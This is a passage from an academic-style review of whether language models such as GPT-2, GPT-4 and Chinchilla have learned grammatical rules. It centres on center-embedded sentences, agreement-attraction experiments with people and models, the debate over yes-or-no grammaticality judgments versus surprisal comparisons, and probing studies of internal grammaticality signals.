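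The psychologist Chaz Firestone had already argued in 2020, mainly about machine vision, that fair comparisons between people and machines need this distinction. A machine may fail a test because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested, just as a person may fail for lack of time or memory. He recommended putting both under similar constraints before comparing them. The philosopher Raphaël Millière also wants to keep the distinction. Suzuki and Sugawara cite his 2024 proposal that experiments could test ideas about linguistic competence by controlling models' training data and intervening on their internal states.

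In his commentary on the article, Millière adds that a model's performance may not reflect its competence, since it might have the right procedure and still fail, or succeed by some other means. To find out which is happening, he suggests running the model on two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and copying part of its internal state from one run into the other. If that part encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the verb the model predicts should change to match.

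Without tests of this kind, a defender could excuse any failure of a language model as a performance error. Futrell and Mahowald's own account of what makes a grammatical description true suggests a test. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea of a "real pattern", a description that predicts a system's behavior far more simply than an account of its detailed workings could. In Dennett's example, aliens use atomic physics to predict that a certain clump of atoms will move toward a coffee shop, but miss the simpler explanation that a person wants coffee.

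By this standard, "subject" is a real category in a language model if using it is the simplest way to predict the model's choice of verbs, even if no single part of the network corresponds to it. For nested sentences, it would not count as a real category if the nearest noun predicted those choices better than the subject did.

### When the correct answer is improbable

Training by prediction may also explain some of the models' unreliability. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict each token from the ones before it would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where the answer's probability should make no difference.

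One of their tests used a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes any message. GPT-4 was correct 51 percent of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words, but only 13 percent of the time when it was improbable.

Both sides of the debate can use this result. A system that reliably followed the procedure would have scored about the same on both kinds of message, so the critics are right that the probability of the text influenced GPT-4 where it should not have. But GPT-4 still decoded 13 percent of the improbable messages. A whole improbable message is very hard to guess by luck, so GPT-4 must have been using the letters of the cipher and not just producing familiar phrases.

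A similar effect in grammar would make a model look better on nested sentences whose correct reading is also the likely one, such as the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog. This is one reason Hardt's tests of GPT-4 on who did what in nested sentences matter. Futrell and Mahowald note that word frequency and plausibility also affect how accurately people understand sentences.

In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and needed fewer intermediate steps in those cases.

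Miller and Chomsky would expect this improvement from a system that knows a procedure but lacks the space to carry it out. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 was such a system, because o1 had also received extra training in reasoning, which may have taught it procedures that GPT-4 lacked. Both models are now old, so these results are more useful for knowing what kind of error to look for than for estimating how often current models make it.

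Next-token prediction biases models toward expecting words that help predict one another to be close together. Futrell and Mahowald think this bias helps models learn language, because such words usually are close together in human languages. For example, "brown" goes next to "box" in "big brown box" because the two words are more closely associated than "big" and "box" are. But center embedding moves a subject away from its verb, so a bias that makes most of English easier to learn could make these sentences harder, much as distance does for people in Gibson's theory.

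### Objections from the commentators

The most detailed grammatical objection comes from the linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt. They ask whether models learn general rules or learn each construction separately. Their evidence concerns sentences in which a word appears far from the position where it is interpreted. In "What did the humans need?", "what" is the object of "need". Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency. Phrases that such a dependency cannot reach into are called islands. For instance, English speakers reject "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" because "the claim that humans need" is an island.

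People apply the same restriction to constructions that look quite different, rejecting both "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". In a 2024 experiment, Howitt and colleagues trained a language model on grammatical sentences of the type "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model then followed the restriction in that construction but lost its sensitivity to it in the "Syntax is easy" type. A learner with one general rule should have improved on both, or at least not become worse at either.

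This matters for center embedding because relative clauses are also filler-gap dependencies. In "the rat the cat killed", the rat is the object of "killed". If models learn each construction separately, mastering relative clauses in simple sentences may not help them much with nested ones. Futrell and Mahowald cite research that found shared internal structure across several filler-gap constructions. Lidz and Howitt reply that this research depends on constructions with very similar surface forms, so they disagree about how far models generalize.

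Lidz and Howitt also emphasize how much text the models need. Futrell and Mahowald concede this, and they acknowledge that models learn things in a different order from children. But they doubt that the lack of an inborn grammar explains these differences, because networks with built-in hierarchical structure learn only somewhat more efficiently than networks without it.

McCoy's commentary reports a more encouraging result for built-in structure. He and his colleagues first trained a network on many invented languages whose syllables followed an established linguistic theory. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also handle words longer than any it had been trained on. These were small networks trained on syllable patterns, so the result may not apply to sentence grammar. But it suggests that a suitable starting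 bias can help a network extend a pattern beyond its training examples, as a model must do to handle deeper nesting.

Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski accuse Futrell and Mahowald of presenting a radical position as a moderate one. In their view, Futrell and Mahowald admit that models may rely on shallow shortcuts, leave the matter unsettled, and then declare that models have learned "the real thing". Heinz and Rawski also dismiss as a truism the claim that linguistic structure is real.

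The criticism of the article's wording is fair. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that simple word-sequence models perform fairly well on parts of BLiMP, and that researchers disagree about the more complex patterns. Choosing the right verb form after "the keys to the cabinet" doesn't show whether a model can handle center-embedding at depth 2. In their response, they rely more on experiments that intervene on a model's internal workings, which they consider more important than tests of behavior. They also warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

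Heinz and Rawski also object to the argument about simplicity. They say its "soft" preferences are really hard constraints, because they depend on fixed assumptions about the network and its task. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every learner has some fixed limits, but that a large network's preferences within those limits explain more about what it learns. Both sides accept that what a network learns depends on its own biases as well as its data. For center embedding, the important question is whether those biases favor nested rules.

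Philip Resnik, a computational linguist, raises a different concern by imagining two aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become excellent conversationalists. He asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Two programs can calculate the same sequence of numbers in different ways, one by repeating a step and the other by calling itself on smaller cases. Futrell and Mahowald think language is such a hard problem that different systems are likely to arrive at similar solutions, but they agree that only research can show whether this has happened.

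Resnik objects to using language models to explain people, though he considers them valuable tools for other research. His objection doesn't settle whether a model has learned the rules of English. A system could match every noun to its verb at any depth by a method no human brain uses. It would be a poor model of human readers, who get lost at depth 2, but it would still be following a hierarchical rule.

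## Whether models fail at nested verb agreement where people succeed

The most direct comparison of people and language models on nested sentences uses subject-verb agreement. As with "kills" and "kill" in the sentence about the rats, the model has to give the correct form of the next verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. Here is one of the hardest openings:

- The actors that the boy behind the daughters …

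The next verb should be "interrupts" rather than "interrupt", because its subject is "the boy". The outer subject, "the actors", gets its verb afterwards, as in "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous". The sentence has only one embedded clause, so its depth is 1, one less than the rat sentence. The phrase "behind the daughters" adds difficulty by separating the inner subject from its verb.

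"Actors" and "daughters" are attractors, nouns that differ in number from the verb's subject and can lead a reader or model to make an agreement error. Psychologists showed in 1991 that people completing a sentence opening such as "The keys to the cabinet" choose the wrong verb form more often when the two nouns differ in number. Attractors also affect reading. "The key to the cabinets were rusty" is as ungrammatical as "The key to the cabinet were rusty", but people read "were" faster after "cabinets".

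The test sentences have three nouns, each singular or plural, which makes eight conditions. A model could choose the inner verb without tracking its subject, by matching the verb to the nearest noun or to the first noun. The strictest tests are the two conditions in which both shortcuts give the wrong verb because the inner subject differs in number from the other two nouns (plural-singular-plural and singular-plural-singular).

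### Italian speakers and a recurrent network

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) compared people with a recurrent neural network on Italian sentences. This older type of model reads one word at a time and carries a memory of fixed size from each word to the next. The network was trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. Very few of its units tracked whether a subject was singular or plural over a long distance, so the researchers predicted that it would fail when it had to track two distant subjects at once, before either verb had appeared.

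The test sentences were of two kinds. In successive sentences, such as "The son says that the boy loves", the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In nested sentences, such as "The son that the boy observes avoids", the second subject and its verb come between the first subject and its verb. Each kind had a short version, with the second subject right beside its verb, and a long version, with a phrase like "next to the fathers" between them.

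The network made almost no errors on successive sentences. On nested ones it did worse on the inner verb than on the outer verb, although the outer subject is further from its verb. In long nested sentences with one singular and one plural subject, it chose the wrong inner verb more than half the time. This is worse than chance, so the network was biased toward the wrong answer. The researchers concluded that the outer subject's grammatical number was already occupying the network's memory.

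Sixty-one Italian-speaking students did a related task. Each read 540 sentences over two sessions, shown one word at a time at two words a second, and had to report anything wrong with them. A third of the sentences contained a verb of the wrong number, and missing one counted as an error.

The students' errors resembled the network's. Both did well on successive sentences, worse on nested ones, and worst on inner verbs when the two subjects differed in number. But the students stayed above chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, where the network had fallen below it. The margin was small (p = 0.028, so guessing alone would produce a result this far from chance about three times in a hundred). Chance is also hard to define in this task, because a student who tended to answer "incorrect" when unsure would have caught more wrong verbs without tracking the subject any better.

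### Transformers with no examples

Transformers can look back at every earlier word, which might help them avoid the recurrent network's problem. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested English versions of the sentences on several transformers, including four sizes of GPT-2 up to GPT-2 XL. With short nested openings like "The keys that the man", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb.

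Adding three words, such as "near the cabinet" in "The keys that the man near the cabinet", was enough to cause failures. All four GPT-2 models fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition, where a singular inner subject came between two plural nouns. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, so distance alone does not explain the failure. RoBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, also fell below chance when a plural subject came between two singular nouns.

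GPT-2 may have avoided that second failure because it favors the plain form of English verbs. "Interrupt" is the plural form, but it also follows "I", "you" and "to", which makes it more common than "interrupts". Favoring the plain form raises accuracy when the inner subject is plural and lowers it when the inner subject is singular. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found this preference in small transformers early in training, for every verb they tested except "be", whose more common form is the singular "is".

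Lakretz and colleagues called the transformers' syntactic processing brittle compared with people's, but the people had done the task in Italian. The study's two Italian transformers did badly even on short nested sentences, probably because they had too little training, so they could not provide a comparison in the same language.

### Giving the model a few examples

Lampinen also pointed out that the students had completed 40 training trials at the start of each session, received feedback after every sentence, and knew that the researchers wanted correct answers, whereas the transformers received only the opening of a sentence. The transformers had learned from web pages full of jokes, hurried posts and grammatical mistakes, so the most probable continuation of a complicated sentence was not necessarily the correct one.

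He therefore gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a few-shot prompt of correct sentences before each test item. The shorter prompts had two sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". The longer ones had eight. Only one or two of those were long nested sentences, and they came from easier conditions. The examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test items. He wrote three versions of each prompt and tested 512 items in each condition.

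The table below gives the percentage of errors on the inner verb. The last column, from his reanalysis of the Italian data, gives the percentage of students who missed an incorrect inner verb the first time they encountered one in that condition after training.

| Outer subject, inner subject, noun before the verb | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples | People, first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
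| singular, singular, singular | 25 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| singular, singular, plural | 72 | 8 | 8 | 33 |
| singular, plural, plural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| singular, plural, singular | 15 | 12 | 4 | 27 |
| plural, plural, plural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| plural, plural, singular | 9 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| plural, singular, singular | 41 | 6 | 6 | 62 |
| plural, singular, plural | 92 | 19 | 16 | 54 |

Without examples, Chinchilla chose the wrong verb in 92 percent of the hardest items. Two short examples reduced this to 19 percent, and the model then did better in every condition than the students had done over the whole experiment. With eight examples, its error rate was under 10 percent in every condition but the hardest, where it was 16 percent. (One of Lampinen's captions says that all the rates were under 10 percent, but his detailed results do not bear this out.)

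A smaller model with 7 billion parameters also made fewer errors than the students in every condition. On the hardest items, its error rate was 25 percent with two examples and 22 percent with eight. This model was still larger than any version of GPT-2, and larger models usually benefit more from examples, so GPT-2 might not have improved as much.

The results without examples suggest that Chinchilla was also biased toward the plain verb form. It was wrong 25 percent of the time even when all three nouns were singular, so that there was no attractor. When the inner subject was plural, its error rate never exceeded 15 percent. Attractors also increased errors. When the inner subject was singular, the error rate rose from 25 to 41 percent with a plural outer subject, to 72 percent with a plural noun before the verb, and to 92 percent with both.

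### How well people do at first

The students did less well when they first saw sentences of the kind that was hardest for the models. Fifty-four percent of the students failed to notice the incorrect verb, which is no better than guessing. They had already completed the training trials, but none of those had included an incorrect verb in a sentence of this kind.

Only 55 students completed the experiment, so the true rate behind the 54 percent result could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 67 percent. Each student saw a wrong inner verb in the hardest condition only five times, and the improvement over those five was not statistically clear (p = 0.063). The data therefore do not show that practice helped, but they also give little support to the claim that people can do the hardest items without it.

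A student who missed an agreement error may still have understood the sentence. The only sign of the error was a verb ending shown for a quarter of a second, and a reader can work out that the boy interrupted the actors without noticing the ending.

### Longer and deeper sentences

Because Chinchilla did so well with eight examples, Lampinen made the sentences harder by either adding two more plural nouns just before the verb, as in "behind the daughters by the bushes in the woods", or embedding the whole sentence in another one, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters". The embedded version has depth 2, like the rat sentence.

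In the hardest condition, the extra nouns before the verb raised the error rate only from 16 to 20 percent, while the extra level of embedding raised it to 39 percent. Lampinen suggested that the model gave more weight to nouns higher in the sentence's structure. He took the results as a sign that it was not relying mainly on distance, since the nouns closest to the verb caused fewer errors than one at the start of the sentence.

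However, plausibility is a simpler explanation. The nouns he added before the verb were all places or objects, such as bushes, benches and statues, while those he added at the start were all people, such as writers and physicists. With verbs like "interrupts", "greets" and "ignores", a model could use plausibility to rule out the bushes as the subject but not the physicists. A test that separated the two explanations would add only nouns that refer to people.

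The model's 39 percent error rate at depth 2 is still evidence of some ability, because agreeing with either the nearest noun or the first noun, both plural, would have given the wrong answer every time. The rate was also lower than the students' error rate at depth 1. But nobody tested the students on the deeper sentences, and the model was much less reliable on them than its results at depth 1 would suggest.

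### What was in the training text

Lampinen checked that none of his test sentences were in Chinchilla's training text. He also searched the text for other sentences with the same pattern, allowing any nouns and verbs, and found 181 matches. Of the 50 he read, 40 began with "The fact that the", and most of the others had similar openings, such as "The probability that the". The first noun was singular in all 50, so none had the same pattern of singular and plural nouns as the hardest test sentences.

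Even the matches that were nested would have been poor examples for learning agreement. At least seven of the 43 contained grammatical errors. In many, meaning alone was enough to identify the subject, because a fact cannot listen or welcome anyone. The test items avoided this clue by using people as both subjects. A search for the deeper pattern found no matches.

These searches probably missed many relevant sentences. The pattern allowed only the prepositions "behind", "before", "beside" and "near" between the inner subject and its verb, so it would not have found "The books that the people in the village read are old", which has the same structure. Lampinen acknowledged that a full search would require parsing all of the training text. His results therefore cannot show how often this structure appeared in the model's training text.

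### What the examples do

The examples may have taught Chinchilla how to handle nested sentences, or it may already have been able to and only needed an indication that correct grammar was wanted. To find out, Lampinen replaced the nested examples with successive ones, such as "The magician says that the journalist is nice". The model still did much better on the hardest items than either chance or the students. Its errors decreased gradually as he put nested examples back. Its ability to match the inner subject to its verb must therefore have come mostly from training.

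If the examples were only a signal, however, a clear instruction should have worked as well. Telling Chinchilla that it was taking part in a language study and should use correct grammar made almost no difference. Introducing the test sentence as one of Noam Chomsky's examples of difficult grammatical sentences reduced errors overall, but the model remained below chance in the hardest condition. Chinchilla was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions, which weakens this evidence.

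The mix of singular and plural nouns in the examples also mattered. When Lampinen shuffled sentences from his prompts together, one new prompt happened to have mostly singular outer subjects with plural inner subjects. With that prompt, the model made more errors on items with the opposite pattern. Examples also raised the error rate for the outer verb of plural-singular-plural sentences, from 4 percent with none to 21 percent with eight. The examples evidently changed which verb forms the model was biased toward, as well as how closely it followed grammar.

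According to Lampinen, the model needed help mainly with the hard items because a fixed preference matters more when other evidence is weak. When attractors weaken the model's information about the subject, a preference for plain verbs can outweigh it and cause an error. A prompt could correct the error by strengthening that information or weakening the preference, and the error rates alone do not show which happened.

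Chinchilla's failure without examples therefore did not show that it lacked the ability to track a nested subject. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call overlooking obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested "auxiliary oversight", which Firestone had also warned about. But Chinchilla's ability was easily disrupted. When the prompt contained one nested example and one simple sentence, the model's error rate in the hardest condition was about as high as the students'.

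### Differences that remain

Adding examples made the comparison fairer, but the tests still differed. The students were tested in Italian, in which verbs mark singular and plural differently, and Chinchilla in English. The students also had an advantage because they judged whole sentences and could change their minds until the end, whereas the model had to choose a verb based only on the words before it.

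Other differences favored the model. It could draw on every earlier word, while the students could not look back. They also had to watch for several kinds of error at once, in hundreds of sentences. Even when all three nouns were plural, 11 percent of them failed to notice the wrong verb at first, so some of their errors were probably lapses of attention. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that people succeed where transformers fail, but it does not precisely measure how much better the model was.

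The comparison also reveals little about how much language experience models and people each needed. Lampinen left open whether a model could learn to handle these sentences from the amount of language a person encounters.

### Later results

All the models in these studies are well out of date. GPT-2 is from 2019 and Chinchilla from 2022. There seem to be no published results on the long nested sentences for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, June 2026) reviewed the research on this task and reported no results newer than Lampinen's. Lappin thinks models do better than people because they can retain much more of what they read than people can.

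More recently, researchers have asked whether models make the same errors as people. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compared surprisal in eleven transformers with human reading times for the same sentences. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and received no examples. Some sentences had an attractor outside the embedded clause, as in "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where "marines" might lead a reader to accept "want" instead of "wants".

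On average, the correct verb in these sentences had a surprisal of 11.2 bits and the incorrect verb 16.5 bits. This 5.3-bit difference means the models typically gave the correct form about 40 times the probability of the incorrect one. They were clearly sensitive to whether the inner subject was singular or plural, at least when it was right next to its verb.

But none of the eleven models reproduced the human pattern of attraction. In people, the attractor had an effect only when the inner subject was singular and the verb was wrong. In most of the models, it also had an effect when the inner subject was plural and the verb was correct. There it made the correct verb easier to predict, although it should, if anything, have made it harder. The models also disagreed with one another, but for sentences with subjects like "The slogan on the posters" they agreed closely with one another and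 largely with people.

Larger models did not match the human pattern more closely, and the two Gemma models, one of which was the largest in the study, matched it least. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that the difference may arise because people, unlike transformers, have to retrieve the subject from a limited memory. They also suggest that transformers may show attraction only because their training text contains human agreement errors.

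## Whether probabilities and yes-or-no judgments reveal grammatical knowledge

The agreement tests compare the probabilities that a model gives to two forms of a verb. Linguists usually test people more directly, by asking whether a sentence is grammatical. In a published exchange that began in 2023, two groups applied these methods to many of the same sentences and reached opposite conclusions about language models. Center embedding was the only construction on which both methods gave poor results.

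### Asking for a yes or no

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences. The models were two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and an early version of ChatGPT. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including center embedding, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Every model judged each sentence ten times. Eighty English speakers, ten for each phenomenon, also judged each sentence ten times.

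The models gave the right answer only 57 percent of the time, and they said "yes" far too often. Because half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers together determine how often it accepted each kind of sentence:

| Model | Correct answers (%) | "Yes" to grammatical sentences (%) | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59 | 69 | 51 |
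| text-davinci-003 | 56 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 57 | 82 | 68 |

All three models accepted grammatical sentences only 11 to 18 percentage points more often than ungrammatical ones. Text-davinci-003 scored very well on the grammatical sentences alone, but a model that always said "yes" would score 100 percent on those.

The models' answers were also unstable. Across repeated judgments of the same sentence, a model gave its less frequent answer almost 20% of the time on average. When text-davinci-002 judged an ungrammatical sentence, its previous answer to that sentence did not predict its next one. People were more consistent, and their accuracy improved as they saw the sentences again.

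The models were only at chance on grammatical center-embedded sentences, even though they tended to say "yes". Dentella and colleagues took this as a sign that the models lacked knowledge of structure, because the models did much better on agreement errors, where nearby words offer more clues. They concluded that the models had learned "neither the relevant rules of grammar" nor the meanings of words.

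That conclusion assumes that a model that has learned the rules could also answer questions about grammar, an assumption Futrell and Mahowald doubted in the case of the "glarts". A model trained on text that never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned the rules and still fail to answer such questions. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that if defenders can dismiss any test as unsuitable for a language model, no result could count against the claim that models know grammar. Their reply is convincing unless the defenders can offer another test that a model might fail.

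### Comparing the sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, turned each of the 80 sentences into a minimal pair and checked which version had the higher probability. For seven of the eight phenomena, the two GPT-3 models always or nearly always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The exception was center embedding, where people had also done badly, with an accuracy of 47.1 percent in the original experiment.

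The size of the difference within a pair also helped predict people's judgments. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more likely people were to accept it. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Hu and colleagues also questioned whether all the human "errors" were errors. For example, 43 percent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classed as ungrammatical. Dentella and colleagues also classed another set of sentences as ungrammatical because they used "themselves" for one person, although many English speakers use the word this way. Some people consistently followed the researchers' classification of these sentences while others accepted all of them, so the two groups may speak slightly different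 varieties of English.

The original comparison was also flawed because people had to press C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models could answer in their own words. When Hu and colleagues gave models the same instructions as people, the bias toward "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by the original classification. How the researchers asked the question therefore partly explains the bias, but it doesn't explain the GPT-3 models' low accuracy.

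The original team answered in two papers. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that more than half the sentences in the new test were not theirs. They also found that Hu and colleagues had scored one model's reply leniently, counting the final letter of "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) added that the original sentences were already online when the newer models were tested, so those models might have seen them in training. They did not show that this had happened, and they accepted that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the older models.

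Their main objection was to testing models on pairs of sentences. People can judge a sentence on its own, so a fair test should have models do the same. They reasoned that if surprisal reflects grammaticality, most sentences below some cut-off should be grammatical and most above it ungrammatical. They tried every possible cut-off on the data from Hu and colleagues. The best one sorted 60 percent of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003. For 13 other models, the best cut-offs sorted between 55 and 61 percent correctly, both on these sentences and on the much larger BLiMP set.

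### How pairs can succeed where a cut-off fails

Both sets of results can be correct, because a sentence's surprisal depends on its length, its words and what it is about, as well as on its grammar. The following four sentences have invented surprisals:

| Sentence | Grammatical? | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barks. | yes | 15 |
| The dog bark. | no | 22 |
| The botanist whom the dentist admires snores. | yes | 62 |
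| The botanist whom the dentist admires snore. | no | 69 |

In each pair, the agreement error adds 7 bits, which makes the ungrammatical sentence 128 times less probable than its partner. Comparing the sentences within each pair therefore identifies the grammatical one both times. But no single cut-off classifies more than three of the four sentences correctly, because "The dog bark" has a much lower surprisal than the grammatical sentence about the botanist. A cut-off of 20 bits wrongly rejects the grammatical botanist sentence, and a cut-off of 65 bits wrongly accepts "The dog bark".

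With more pairs, the cut-off does even worse. If there are *n* pairs and the surprisal ranges of different pairs do not overlap, the best cut-off sorts *n* + 1 of the 2*n* sentences correctly. For 80 pairs, that is 81 out of 160, or 51 percent, even though the comparison within pairs is right every time. Dividing each surprisal by the number of words does not help either. The four averages are about 5, 7.3, 8.9 and 9.9 bits per word, so the sentences stay in the same order. This is because botanists and dentists are mentioned less often in text than dogs.

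Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this reasoning into a theory. They treat a sentence as the product of a message that someone wants to express and a process that usually, but not always, follows the grammar. The probability of a sentence is then a sum over every message *m* that could have led to it, with and without an error:

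P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | *m*, *g*) × P(*g* | *m*) × P(*m*)

The variable *g* records whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically. If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message, P(*m*). An ungrammatical sentence that is one error away has a probability of roughly ε × *A* × P(*m*), where ε is the chance of an error and *A* reflects how many different errors were possible and how probable the neighboring messages are. Dividing the grammatical sentence's probability by the ungrammatical one's cancels P(*m*) and leaves 1/(ε*A*), which is 128 for both pairs in the example above. Applying a cut-off to each sentence's probability does not cancel P(*m*), which varies enormously between messages.

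A grammatical sentence can have a higher surprisal than an ungrammatical one even when both are very short. GPT-2 gave "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, but less strongly when the sentences differed more in meaning. This is evidence that surprisal doesn't depend only on grammaticality, since all ungrammatical sentences should then be about equally improbable. Differences in probability also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. In English this correlation weakened as the meanings diverged, as the theory predicts, but there was no clear sign of that in Chinese.

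GPT-2 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80 percent of the English pairs. Hu and colleagues also tested how well probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that weren't paired. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores better than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tried raw probability and four adjusted versions, including ones that accounted for sentence length and for how common the words are. None of the five had an AUC above 0.75.

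This answers the argument from cut-offs well, since even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would fail that test if its probabilities also reflected what is likely in the world. But it does not show that models have such knowledge. Leivada and colleagues suggest that models favor well-formed sentences just because the training text contains more of them. Given "The dog barks" and "The dog bark", familiarity with the words "dog barks" would be enough for a model to favor the first. Familiarity explains Chinchilla's success on nested agreement less convincingly, because the nearest noun there favored the wrong verb.

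### Looking for grammaticality inside a model

Even if a model's output mixes grammar with other factors, its internal states might represent grammar separately. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some property of a sentence from these numbers. Some probes predict the sentence's tree structure, but two papers from 2026 use probes to predict only whether the sentence is grammatical. Both use linear probes, which multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

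In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) copied 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, then damaged the copies by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighboring words. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using a model's internal state at the last token. They tested six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

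The probes worked on sentences whose errors were much subtler than the damage in their training examples. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the AUC on BLiMP was about 0.6 for probability and 0.76 for the probe. On CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, it was about 0.69 for probability and 0.81 for the probe. Because the probe scores each sentence by itself, it partly meets the demand for a test that doesn't rely on sentence pairs.

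The probe was also often better than probability at choosing between paired sentences. For subject-verb agreement in BLiMP, it was 94 percent accurate in the same Llama model, compared with 82 percent for probability. But for sentences that leave out repeated words, the probe was 78 percent accurate and probability 86 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their probe was measuring plausibility instead of grammar. They used pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than probability at picking out the more plausible sentence, as expected of a measure of grammar. Its scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with probability.

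Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states for grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical sentences, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The probe uses a direction in the space of the model's internal states. It classifies a new sentence as grammatical if the model's state for that sentence, minus the overall average state, has a positive component along that direction. Almost nothing in the probe can be adjusted, so it has little opportunity to learn grammar by itself.

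Li and Kim built the probe from example sentences in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 kinds of contrast in BLiMP. They counted a success when the probe was at least 5 percentage points more accurate than probes built with shuffled labels. The probe succeeded on 13.4 percent of the contrasts for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94 percent for the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

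To separate grammaticality from probability, they trained another set of probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied only on probability should then have classified new sentences the wrong way round, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Switching to implausible test sentences reduced accuracy by about 1 point on average.

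They also looked at when the signal appeared. An ungrammatical sentence usually has a word after which no continuation can be correct. Probes could detect the error at that word but not at the word before it, so the models registered errors as they processed the sentence.

These results weaken Katzir's claim that a language model does not distinguish correctness from likelihood. The models' internal states contain at least some information about correctness that does not simply repeat the probability. But even in the five models with the strongest signals, Li and Kim's successful probes classified only about two-thirds of English sentences correctly. The models may not use this information to choose words, and Li and Kim acknowledge that they have not linked it to an analysis of sentence structure. They also point out that the training text may include linguistics papers with examples labeled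 as ungrammatical.

There is even less evidence on center embedding. BLiMP has categories for agreement, islands and filler-gap dependencies, but none for clauses nested inside one another. A probe could do well on every BLiMP category without detecting that a depth-2 sentence has too few verbs.

### When a verb is missing

A missing verb was exactly the error in the center-embedded sentences that Dentella and colleagues used. Their examples came from a 1999 study by Gibson and Thomas, and one of the grammatical ones, in shortened form, was:

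- The manuscript that the student who the catalog had confused was studying was missing a page.

The sentence has depth 2. Its three subjects are the manuscript, the student and the catalog, and each has its own verb. Without "was studying", the student has no verb and the sentence is ungrammatical. But Gibson and Thomas found that English speakers rated sentences without the middle verb about as highly as complete ones, an effect called the missing-verb illusion. They proposed that a reader waiting for three verbs has too much to hold in memory and forgets one.

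The illusion explains the human score of 47.1 percent. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete sentences, that score means people accepted the incomplete ones about 6 percentage points more often. Only ten people judged these sentences, so the preference may be due to chance. Still, the scoring counted accepting an incomplete sentence as a mistake, although Gibson and Thomas had found that response to be normal.

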